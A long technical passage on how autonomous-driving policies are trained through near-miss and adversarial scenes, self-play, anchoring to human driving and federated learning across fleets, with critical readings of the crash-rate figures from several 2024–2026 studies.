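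Near misses are also a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, Liu told Michigan Engineering. If one attempt in a million ends in a crash, about one in a thousand is a near miss, so a batch of 10,000 attempts contains about ten near misses but usually no crash. In Liu and Feng's theorem, counting near misses as critical events lowers the rarity *r* from 6 to about 3.

According to Michigan Engineering, tests at Mcity showed a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, although a caption in the same article says "up to 90%". Neither this article nor the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* gives the baseline, how safety was measured or how much of the testing used a real car. We can't infer how much from the location, because the university has also run virtual-reality tests at Mcity, with a person in a car and a simulation running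 alongside.

A 90% reduction in crashes could mean a fall from 20 to 2 in a hundred staged attacks or from 10 to 1 in a billion miles, so the test conditions matter. The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline was the policy before any retraining, the figure combines the benefit of retraining on near misses with that of retraining on crashes. Only a comparison with a policy retrained on crashes alone would isolate the effect of the near misses.

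*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the car together with the surrounding vehicles, which are rewarded for near misses and learn to cause them. These vehicles became more aggressive as training went on, and the paper reports that the car's driving improved significantly.

### Attacks that no driver could survive

If every possible action ends in the same crash at the same moment, the policy has nothing to learn from it. With a return of −100 for every action, the expected policy gradient is

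$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,(-100)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = -100\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The crash adds noise to the batch without favouring any action.

Training on such scenes can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose the car cannot prevent the crash but can delay it from the tenth step to the twentieth by crawling. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return improves from about −35 to about −12. Training therefore rewards crawling even though the crash still happens, and the policy may then crawl in ordinary traffic too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites the Michigan and Tsinghua study for the point that unsolvable scenes can also make training collapse.

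AlignADV tries to produce attacks that are dangerous but solvable. It takes a recorded scene, picks one vehicle near the car and generates several paths that this vehicle might follow. A rule-based expert driver then attempts each path in simulation. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of its own route. AlignADV then uses direct preference optimisation, a method first developed for language models, to adjust the generator so that solvable paths become more probable than unsolvable ones. If the expert fails on every path, the adjustment favours those on which the expert gets further.

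The expert is an imperfect test of what a car could survive. It has access to every vehicle's future path, so it can brake for a cut-in that no real car could foresee, and AlignADV may accept an unfair attack. The expert also responds to a threat from the front or side only by braking, so AlignADV may reject a scene in which a good driver could avoid a crash by swerving.

### Choosing scenes for the policy as it is now

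The policy also learns little from a solvable scene it has already mastered, so AlignADV predicts which scenes the current policy will fail and uses those more often. It records the policy's acceleration and steering in a fixed set of traffic states, which gives a "behavioural fingerprint". A network then predicts failure from the fingerprint, the policy's actions in states from an earlier run of the scene, and estimates of their value.

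The policy failed in 88.5% of the scenes that the network ranked in the hardest tenth. Without the fingerprint, the failure rate was still 87.4%, so most of the useful information came from the other inputs.

Mei and colleagues tested the trained policies in recorded traffic and in traffic with an attacking vehicle.

| Training scenes | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|
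| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Compared with training on unrestricted attacks, the full system cut the crash rate by 26% in recorded traffic, the figure Mei and colleagues emphasise, but by only 12% under attack. In recorded traffic, better scene selection helped more than making the attacks solvable. Making them solvable improved the result by about 1.2 percentage points, less than the typical variation between training runs, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence that unsolvable attacks were harming the baseline's performance. The policy completed more of its route after training on solvable attacks, which fits the idea that it had become less cautious.

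AlignADV needed 564,274 training steps to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%, or 59% of the baseline's 950,002. That ratio depends heavily on the threshold, since the baseline finished at 15.95%, just below it. To complete 75% of the route on average, AlignADV needed 68% of the baseline's steps. Because only one vehicle attacks in each scene, these results do not show whether training against cooperating attackers would work better.

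Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, argue that difficulty and risk are poor substitutes for the real goal of good driving after training. They train policies for the same time on different mixtures of scenes and keep the mixtures that produce the best drivers. The program then recombines and slightly alters these mixtures for the next stage, in which each policy starts from the trained weights of a parent. The title refers to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

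The kind of challenge in the best mixtures changed from one stage to the next. The full search reduced what Ye and colleagues call performance loss by up to 25.07%, and a fixed schedule based on the same pattern reduced it by 19.13%. The search takes a lot of computation because it has to train a policy on each mixture to evaluate it. Testing twenty mixtures at each of ten stages, for instance, would require 200 rounds of training. The search also keeps whatever works best at each stage, so it can discard a mixture that would have led to better results later.

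### Learning from takeovers

Cars on the road also provide training scenes through disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. The recording then includes a competent driver's correction, which a crash recording lacks. It does not include what the policy would have done next, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the scene to find out whether the takeover prevented a crash. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a policy that imitates every correction may become too cautious.

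Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, automate the decision to take over. In their system, SAGE, a set of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps. From these predictions SAGE computes a risk score, which the researchers call "fear":

$$F = w\,\hat{c} + (1 - w)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Here *ĉ* is the predicted probability of a safety violation, *σ̂* measures the uncertainty of the prediction, and *w* sets their relative weight. An expert takes over when *F* exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when the networks' recent predictions have been poor, so SAGE hands control to the expert at a lower score in unfamiliar surroundings. With equal weights, a predicted risk of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a score of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.66 on a familiar road and 0.34 on an unfamiliar one, the expert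 takes over only on the unfamiliar road.

The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. SAGE records the expert's actions during each takeover and trains the policy to imitate them, while reinforcement learning steers the policy away from actions with high risk scores. Hu and colleagues warn that too much "fear" makes the car overly conservative, while too little exposes it to catastrophic failure. They report fewer safety violations, with task performance comparable to that of strong baselines. They tested SAGE on simulated routes, recorded traffic, hidden pedestrians and a real ground robot, which is much easier to test safely than a car.

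SAGE's uncertainty term averages the uncertainty that each network outputs for its own prediction, so it does not measure how far the networks disagree. If one network confidently predicts that the car will stop in time and another confidently predicts that it will slide, the average is low even though the predictions conflict. SAGE also can detect a poor prediction only after the next state has arrived, which is too late to lower the threshold for the first moment of a surprise.

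*World Engine* trains a model in simulated variations of recorded scenes that the model would probably have failed. The method needs neither an expert nor a takeover, and it can use recordings in which the human driver noticed no danger. However, it relies on the simulation to predict correctly what would have happened if the car had followed the model's path.

### Learning the generator's habits

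A policy can also improve in training by learning how its attackers usually behave. Suppose the generator's vehicles always drift slightly left before they cut in. The policy may learn to brake whenever it detects that drift, and its crash rate under these attacks will fall sharply. It would still crash when a real driver cuts in without drifting. New scenes from the same generator cannot reveal the problem, because they contain the same drift.

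A retrained policy may learn to recognise the attackers it trained against instead of learning to avoid crashes. Engineers can detect this by testing the policy on failures from a different method. The following figures are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Crash rate in | Before retraining | Learned to avoid crashes | Learned the attackers' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes from the training generator | 30% | 8% | 8% |
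| Scenes from a different method | 30% | 14% | 29% |
| Ordinary traffic | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two methods should differ in more than their random starting points. If learning attackers supplied the training scenes, the test scenes could come from reconstructed real crashes or from random changes to recorded traffic. Engineers should also run the second search from scratch against both the old and the new policy, with the same amount of computing time for each. If they only replay the old policy's failures, the new policy may pass because the attack misses its slightly different path.

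The studies above provide part of this test. Mei and colleagues found their 26% reduction in recorded traffic without generated attacks, so the policy cannot have achieved it just by recognising the attackers. Ye and colleagues kept their final test scenes separate from those they used to choose between mixtures. This prevents the choice from inflating the result, but it guards against shared habits only if the two sets come from different sources. *World Engine* used reconstructed scenes for both training and testing, so a quirk of the reconstructions could have helped the model in both.

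Engineers also have to keep the second method out of training. Once they retrain the policy on the failures it finds, the policy can learn the patterns typical of those failures too, and they need another method for the next test.

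## Training many learning drivers in the same traffic

In self-play, every car tries to reach its own destination, whereas in adversarial retraining the surrounding traffic learns to cause trouble for the car being trained. Copies of one driving policy control all the cars, and each copy's experience improves the same network. The drivers collaborate only by sharing this experience, because each one is normally rewarded just for its own journey.

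### How self-play works

The simulator might place fifty cars at random points on a map and give each a destination. At every time step, the same network computes an action for each car from what that car can observe. The simulator then moves all the cars, checks for collisions and calculates each car's reward. After many steps, the program pools the experience of all fifty cars, updates the network with a policy-gradient method and uses the new version for every car.

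At first the cars drive almost at random. They stop in junctions, drift across lanes and run into each other, creating unscripted dangerous situations. As the network improves, harder problems replace these mistakes, such as two competent drivers trying to enter the same gap. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent at the same rate as the policy.

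Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked how their policy improved as it trained in the Gigaflow simulator. They measured training in state transitions, where one transition is one car moving through one time step. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million transitions, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. Cars in the leftmost lane still usually failed after 5 billion, and all the cars merged reliably only after 100 billion.

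Competent traffic also brings back the curse of rarity, since most of what it produces is orderly driving. Gigaflow deals with this by measuring how far each result differs from what the critic network expected. In its simplest form, this "advantage" is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

On an empty straight road the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage *A* is close to zero and the policy learns very little from the step. The program discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest advantage. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles training speed. Liu and Feng's critical-only estimate is similar, but it requires someone to define which events are critical.

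### Varying the vehicles, goals and rewards

Gigaflow uses the same network to control cars, cyclists, pedestrians and trucks. It gives each road user a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres, its own limits on speed and acceleration, and a destination with up to three waypoints. If every car had the same body and reward, the copies of the network would drive alike and rarely create unexpected situations for each other.

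The reward also varies between cars. A car with a small penalty for red lights will probably run them, and a few cars may even drive against the traffic. The network receives the reward weights of the car it controls but not those of the others, so it can't determine whether an approaching car will stop. After training, engineers can make the policy drive cautiously by choosing suitable weights.

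Some cars are deliberately defective. Up to 5% occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The program excludes their experience from training, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without imitating them. These defective cars keep the traffic dangerous even after the policy has mastered normal driving. But the traffic varies only in the ways the designers chose, so the motorcyclist lying in the road from the earlier example will never appear unless somebody adds him.

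### What the crash figures measured

Gigaflow's full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. In a separate test, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

All the traffic in that test was made up of copies of the policy, each set to put safety first. The researchers also reduced the random noise in the cars' movements and let the policy act more often than in training. The distance and the 17.5 years it took imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour. The result shows that cautious copies can share a simulated city for a long time, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would crash when driving among people.

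Tests with unfamiliar drivers are more informative about that, though much shorter. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded streets, the other cars followed simple rules for keeping their distance. The Gigaflow policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. In most of the others, a rule-based car had swerved into the policy's car or the scene had begun with road users already overlapping.

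Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used far less computing power in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, training on recorded street layouts for a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes of nine seconds each, 0.44% of the cars collided and 0.31% left the road. The other cars were again copies of the policy, and there were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Many of the cars also had almost nothing to do because they started right beside their goals. Without those cars, the reported rates were 0.5% for collisions and 0.6% for leaving the road. A 0.5% chance of a collision in nine seconds amounts to one collision per 30 minutes of driving.

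This policy also failed in situations that were rare in its training. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training scenes had to reverse or make a U-turn. When the researchers placed the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes that the policy had handled perfectly, only 53.5% of the cars reached them. Fifteen minutes of further training raised this to 100% on the same 13 scenes, but it is unclear how well the new skill would carry over to others.

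### An attempt to bring self-play to Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe an attempt to build a system like Gigaflow for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They replaced the synthetic maps with a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. They trained two networks, one similar to Gigaflow's and one Transformer, the design used in language models. Each had about a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's.

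They also varied each car's tyre grip and its response to steering and acceleration, and hid these values from the policy. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration response made no real progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle physics. Training took 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

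The team then tested the Transformer in scenes built on the Tartu map. When the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 scenes, although for left turns it often did so only in the last three seconds. In another 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would have made them collide. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road in 59% of cases. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so priority evidently depended on something else.

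The policy's behaviour at crosswalks was similarly inconsistent. It stopped for 39% of the pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of scenes it drove across in front. The reward didn't include courtesy to pedestrians, so the yielding that did occur had emerged from training to avoid collisions.

On CARLA's standard test routes, the Transformer scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, which had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and found several causes:

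- Red lights: the reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In 16% of the 110 violations they examined, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others were cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training simulator did not.
- Stop signs: the Tartu map does not distinguish these from give-way signs, so the policy had no reason to stop at an empty junction. In 14% of 117 violations, however, it failed to stop when another vehicle was coming and created a dangerous situation.
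- Standoffs: the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again.

The researchers conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They changed the maps, the networks and the amount of training together, so they can't tell which change caused the gap between the policy and Gigaflow. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights even though, as far as the team could tell, its penalty for doing so was much the same, so self-play does not inevitably produce that fault. The confusion over priority may be harder to train away, because training puts little pressure on cars that never collide to change who gives way.

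### Conventions that people do not follow

A merge between two cars shows why. Each car can go or yield. If only one goes, it earns 1 and the other earns 0.9 because of the delay. If both go, they crash, and if both yield, neither makes progress. The table lists the ramp car's reward first.

| | Highway car goes | Highway car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car goes | −100, −100 | 1, 0.9 |
| Ramp car yields | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

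Two conventions work perfectly. The highway car can always go first, as people generally expect, or the ramp car can. The rewards add up to 1.9 either way, so chance events early in training may decide which convention the copies adopt. If they settle on letting the ramp car go first, they will never crash with each other, and testing them together will reveal no problem.

If a person drives the highway car and refuses to yield with probability *h*, going first is worth 1 − 101*h* to the ramp car and yielding is worth 0.9*h*. Going first is therefore better only if *h* is below about 1%. In training with copies of itself, *h* was zero, so the policy learned to go first, which was the right action there but is very dangerous on a real highway.

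The best action in driving depends on what the other person expects. This is not true of chess, where one player's loss is the other's gain, so a sound strategy against a perfect copy is also safe against a weaker opponent. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use the word "alien" for driving conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. They point out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

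Gigaflow's random reward weights reduce the danger, because some highway cars in training do not yield and the ramp car learns not to rely on them yielding. Gigaflow's reward also has separate terms for driving in the right direction, staying near the lane centre and avoiding unnecessary reversing. Designers have to think of each term in advance, and the Tartu team has not yet found a general way to compute whether a car properly gave way.

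### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Instead of writing every convention into the reward, designers can penalise the policy for acting in ways that people would not. They first train a model on recorded driving to estimate how probable each action would be for a human. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

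The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy and the human model give every action the same probability. The coefficient β sets the weight of this divergence.

If the human model gives a 95% probability that the ramp car yields, a policy that goes first 99% of the time has a divergence of about 2.9, while one that yields 90% of the time has a divergence of only 0.02. Both conventions earn the two cars the same total reward, so even a small β can lead the cars to learn the human convention if it acts before the other is established. This may partly explain why a little human data can have a large effect.

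Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *SPACER*, with a human model that is given the whole scene, while each car is given only its surroundings. They also tried rewarding each action directly for its probability under the human model, but this helped less and made the driving less varied. On Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic, their method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the best imitation model. They note that the benchmark can penalise good driving, for example when a car drives straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park.

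Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used a much smaller model of human driving, trained on as little as 30 minutes of driving, and swapped the two policies in the penalty. They tested the result among recorded human drivers, who follow their original paths whatever the car does.

| Result among recorded drivers | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the policy | 2.1% | 0.7% |
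| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with neither failure | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The policy caused a third as many collisions but left the road more than twice as often, so the proportion of successful drives hardly changed. The remaining collisions were less severe. In a closely related comparison, the share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 24 kilometres per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored cars also took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish their scenes instead of 3.8, partly because they kept larger gaps and yielded more.

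Training directly against the recorded drivers reduced at-fault collisions in the same test further, to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Those policies did worse among copies of themselves, with rates of 0.8% to 1.2%. Each training method thus prepares a policy best for the kind of driver it trained with, which is a reason to test every policy among both kinds.

Anchoring has drawbacks beyond slower driving. The method of Chang and colleagues needs a human model trained on a large dataset, and each training run takes one to two days. *TerraZero* argues that imitation penalties tie a policy to recorded driving when self-play could explore beyond it. This matters most in rare situations, where half an hour of recordings contains hardly any examples and the human model's predictions may be unreliable. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%,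 although some of those collisions were physically almost impossible to avoid.

### Pedestrians who learn to wait

Gigaflow moves pedestrians by the same simplified physics as cars, and the Tartu pedestrians follow fixed paths. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and goals. *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already trained cars with learning pedestrians whose perception was unreliable, and argued that this prepares a car for a wider range of behaviour.

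Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained one car with 12 pedestrians, who decided at each moment whether to go or wait. Each pedestrian had a tendency to jaywalk that the car could not observe. The car had collisions in 14% of episodes, compared with 20% for a car trained among scripted pedestrians who never waited.

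That comparison changes both the car and the pedestrians. Aryan and colleagues also tested each car with both kinds of pedestrian, in 500 episodes per combination.

| Collisions (goals reached) | Pedestrians never wait | Pedestrians learned when to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained among scripted pedestrians | 20% (65%) | 16% (65%) |
| Car trained with learning pedestrians | 16% (76%) | 14% (78%) |

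The new car reduces collisions by four percentage points with pedestrians who never wait, and by two with pedestrians who have learned to wait. The rest of the six-point improvement comes from the pedestrians, who received a small bonus during training for waiting near a fast-approaching car. Real pedestrians may also wait for a fast car, but collisions avoided because pedestrians wait are not evidence that the car has learned to drive better.

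The co-trained car probably became somewhat safer, since it had fewer collisions with both kinds of pedestrian. But a difference of four percentage points over 500 episodes is only 20 collisions, not far beyond what chance could produce. The evidence that it became more capable is stronger, because with the same scripted pedestrians it reached its goal in 76% of episodes instead of 65%.

Jaywalking remained a weakness. It made up 13% of crossings but was involved in 62% of collisions, and the car still averaged 8.1 metres per second, close to its top speed, within three metres of a jaywalker. But removing jaywalking altogether reduced the collision rate only from 16% to 15%, so many of those collisions may have had other causes, or the same pedestrians may have been hit at crosswalks instead. Aryan and colleagues stress that their 14% is a relative result under deliberately difficult conditions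 and that a real car would need additional safety layers.

### Self-play from camera images

In most of this work, the simulator gives the policy exact positions and speeds, sometimes even for cars that a real driver could not see. Two projects from 2026 instead give the policy simple drawings of what a camera would show, with vehicles as coloured boxes.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher policy by ordinary self-play with exact positions. A second policy, the student, then drove every car using only the drawings, and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation it reached. Finally, they adapted the part of the student that processes images to work with real camera pictures. In realistic reconstructions of city streets, the student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained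 to imitate human drivers.

Rowe and colleagues also measured the effect of training alongside other learning drivers. A simpler student scored 33.2 when it had controlled all the cars during training and 30.1 when it had controlled only one. They attribute the gain partly to more varied encounters and partly to collecting training data from every car in a scene.

The student did worse than the imitation policy in the most hostile traffic, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. The imitation policy tended to drive fast and often outran cars that were trying to hit it, whereas the student yielded to them and got stuck. Across all the tests, the student's collisions happened at 1.95 metres per second on average, compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy.

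A teacher that knows about hidden cars can also teach decisions that the student has no way to justify. For example, the teacher may brake for a car behind a truck when the student can see only the truck. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi et al., 2026) avoids this by training a policy without a teacher. The policy learned directly from the drawings over about 35 million kilometres of self-play and drove nearly as well as one given exact positions. It also learned to slow down where something blocked its view and to speed up again once it could see that the road was clear, as the left-turning car behind the truck needed to do in the earlier example. The policy has not yet been adapted to real camera images, and the drawings' boxes and lines cannot show debris, bad weather or an unusual obstacle.

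## Sharing experience across a fleet

Self-play pools the experience of simulated drivers, but a simulator contains only what its designers put in it. Cars on real roads also encounter things that nobody thought to simulate, though each car does so rarely. If an event happens once every 10 million kilometres, a car that drives 100,000 kilometres a year will encounter it about once a century, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars will encounter it about ten times a year.

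If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of meeting a rare event in a given year, and the encounters are independent, the chance that the whole fleet misses it that year is about 1 in 22,000. The same fleet would meet an event a hundred times rarer once every ten years on average. The cars share experience to make one another safer, and how much the other 999 learn from an encounter depends on what the car that had it sends them.

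### Logs, episodes or model updates

The simplest method is to send every car's raw logs to one data centre, where engineers can later search them for events that nobody was looking for at the time. The drawback is the volume of data. If a car's sensors produce 20 megabytes a second and it drives for 2,500 hours a year, it records 180 terabytes a year, and 1,000 such cars record 180 petabytes.

Cars can instead send only selected episodes, which the server stores in a common training buffer. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of people who work with such data, describes companies remotely changing their cars' recording settings to capture particular scenes, such as vehicles overtaking in tunnels. At 20 megabytes a second, a 30-second episode takes 600 megabytes, so ten encounters a year take only 6 gigabytes. Q-learning can use these episodes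 even if an older policy was driving when they were recorded, because its update needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. However, a car sends an episode only if a rule selects it, so an event that no rule covers may never reach the buffer.

In federated learning, each car trains its own copy of the model and sends the updated weights but keeps its recordings. This does not necessarily save bandwidth. At four bytes per weight, an update to a network with 100 million weights is 400 megabytes, so one round of training with 1,000 cars requires 400 gigabytes of uploads.

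The stronger reason for federated learning is that some recordings cannot leave the car or the company. A company that controls its fleet's data can pool the logs centrally, so federated learning is most useful between companies or where privacy rules prevent pooling.

### How averaging dilutes a rare lesson

In each round of federated learning, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server combines the results. The usual method is federated averaging, which Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PALCAS*, write as

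$$\theta^{r+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^r$$

Here θₖʳ is participant *k*'s weights after its training in round *r*, *n*ₖ is the number of samples it collected, and *n* is the total for all *K* participants.

If 1,000 cars collect the same number of samples, each contributes one thousandth of the average. Suppose one car meets the rare event, and its training raises a particular weight by 1, which is enough for the car to handle the event correctly. If the other cars leave that weight unchanged, the average rises by only 0.001. In practice, their training also shifts the weight a little. If those shifts are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is about three times the useful change.

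Pooling the logs does not by itself remove this dilution. If each car takes one training step per round, averaging the results is equivalent to taking one step on the pooled data, where the event is just as rare. But engineers who have the recording can find the event, vary it and train on it many times, as they do with failures found in simulation. If the server receives only weights, they cannot easily identify which of the 1,000 updates reflects the event.

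Averaging can also hide a danger that one car has already learned to expect. Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, study critics that predict a range of possible returns instead of only the average. Suppose each critic predicts ten equally likely returns for a merge. In 999 cars all ten are 1, but in the car that has crashed the worst is −100. If averaging the weights also averages the predictions, the worst return in the shared critic is

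$$\frac{999 \times 1 - 100}{1000} \approx 0.9$$

Every car, including the one that crashed, now predicts a good result even in the worst case. Millard and colleagues call this effect "mean-smearing" and demonstrate a version of it in a simple experiment that doesn't involve driving.

### Remedies and what they assume

The server can give some cars more weight. If the car that encountered the event received half of the total weight, the useful change would be 0.5 instead of 0.001. But the server has to identify that car, so the car must have detected that something unusual happened. The extra weight also spreads the effects of that car's peculiarities, such as a badly calibrated camera.

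Some methods favour agreement instead. *FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) combines driving models trained by imitation, giving more influence to models whose internal representations of a scene resemble the others'. This assumes that what the models share is more reliable, which works against a lesson that only one of them has learned. To limit the loss, Lian and López divide half of the total weight equally among the models. Each of their three contributors therefore keeps at least one sixth of the total, but with 1,000 contributors the guaranteed share would be only 1 in 2,000.

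Choosing fewer contributors also reduces dilution. If the server selects ten cars instead of a thousand, each car's share rises from a thousandth to a tenth. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) considers uncertainty when choosing which cars help train a model that predicts other road users' movements. One of its examples of high uncertainty is a four-way intersection where a car could go straight or turn either way. Uncertainty can therefore be high at an ordinary intersection as well as in a rare event.

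With a common buffer, the server can use prioritised replay, which draws an episode more often if the network predicted its outcome badly. Suppose ten episodes in a million show the event. A random batch of 1,000 contains one of them about 1% of the time. If each has 1,000 times the priority of an ordinary episode, a batch contains about ten of them on average. A broken sensor also causes large prediction errors, so prioritised replay can favour unimportant episodes too. The network may also memorise the ten recordings, as it can when retrained on a single crash. In federated learning, each car can apply prioritised replay to its own recordings, but the server still divides the resulting update by 1,000.

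Millard and colleagues try to preserve what each car has learned about bad outcomes. Each car stores its critic's recent predictions, gives more weight to the pessimistic ones, and limits how far the next critic can move from them. This can keep the car that crashed from forgetting the danger. It helps the other cars less, because the stored predictions aren't shared, and what the crashed car learned still reaches the others only through the average.

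### What the experiments measured

The learners in *PALCAS* are three roadside units, not cars. Each controls when the connected cars on its own 800 metres of a simulated five-lane highway change lanes, accelerate or brake. Ibork and colleagues simulated the traffic in SUMO and the radio communication in a second program. They compared federated learning to a single central controller and to three units that learned separately. The table shows the proportion of connected cars involved in a collision.

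| Connected cars in traffic | Federated | Central controller | Separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.63% | 4.80% | 8.00% |
| 10% | 5.70% | 3.22% | 8.31% |
| 20% | 4.99% | 4.73% | 7.51% |
| 40% | 3.70% | 3.04% | 8.12% |
| 60% | 2.45% | 3.05% | 10.00% |

Federated learning beat separate learning throughout, but it beat the central controller only when 60% of the cars were connected, and then by less than one standard deviation. The separate units shared neither data nor model updates, so the comparison with them does not isolate the effect of averaging. The reward made a larger difference. Without the part of the reward that encourages cars to change lanes in time for their exit, the federated system's collision rate with 60% of the cars connected was 26.32%.

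*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained ten agents in a digital twin, a simulation based on data from a real system. The twin reproduces part of the I-695 highway in Baltimore, using drone recordings and the simulators SUMO and CARLA. The agents learned to control a car's speed when the vehicles ahead of and behind it both brake to a stop. A single agent avoided a collision in 73.45% of scenarios, compared with 82.62% for ten agents with federated averaging. When the server also collected some attempts of its own to reduce the noise in training, the single agent reached 89.46% and the ten agents 100%. This noise reduction improved the single agent's result more than sharing did.

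In the highway experiment of Millard and colleagues, five participants drove in traffic with different densities and target speeds. They had accidents in 81.1% of episodes when they learned alone and 73.6% when they averaged their critics. Training the policies to give more weight to bad outcomes lowered the rate to 67.8%, and limiting changes to the critics lowered it further to 65.3%. Averaging helped despite the smearing. But a policy that crashes in most episodes still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, so the result offers little evidence about events that a car would meet once in a century.

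None of these driving experiments tested rare situations separately. Zhang and colleagues designed their digital twin to generate rare and complex cases, but their main results combine more than 50,000 scenarios into one rate. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) trains 50 simulated vehicles to choose routes, and measures their average travel time and how many arrive.

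The closest experiment to a separate test is another by Millard and colleagues, in which six participants moved objects around a grid with a hidden hazard. Catastrophes occurred in 3.2% of episodes with separate learning, 2.4% with plain averaging and 1.7% with the full method. However, the full method also lowered the average return from 555 to 436. A direct test for driving would put a rare event into one car's training and measure how well the other cars handle it before and after sharing.

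### Different cars and different cities

What one vehicle learns can be wrong for another. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, while a truck that brakes at 4 needs 50. If averaging produces a policy that starts braking at 37.5 metres, the car stops early and the truck crashes. The policy can avoid this compromise if it receives the vehicle's braking ability as an input and learns how to use it. *The Actor-Critic Update Order Matters for PPO in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with two kinds of learning car that accelerate and brake differently on simulated roads from Hong Kong.

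Lian and López used four simulated towns in CARLA to study differences between places. In the table, the driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, and the other columns show the success rate in two groups of tests.

| Training | Driving score | Emergency braking | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 13 alone | 50.0 | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| Town 3 alone | 41.9 | 18.9% | 63.3% |
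| Four models, averaged once | 7.1 | 0% | 0% |
| FedE2E, one upload per model | 55.9 | 28.3% | 46.7% |
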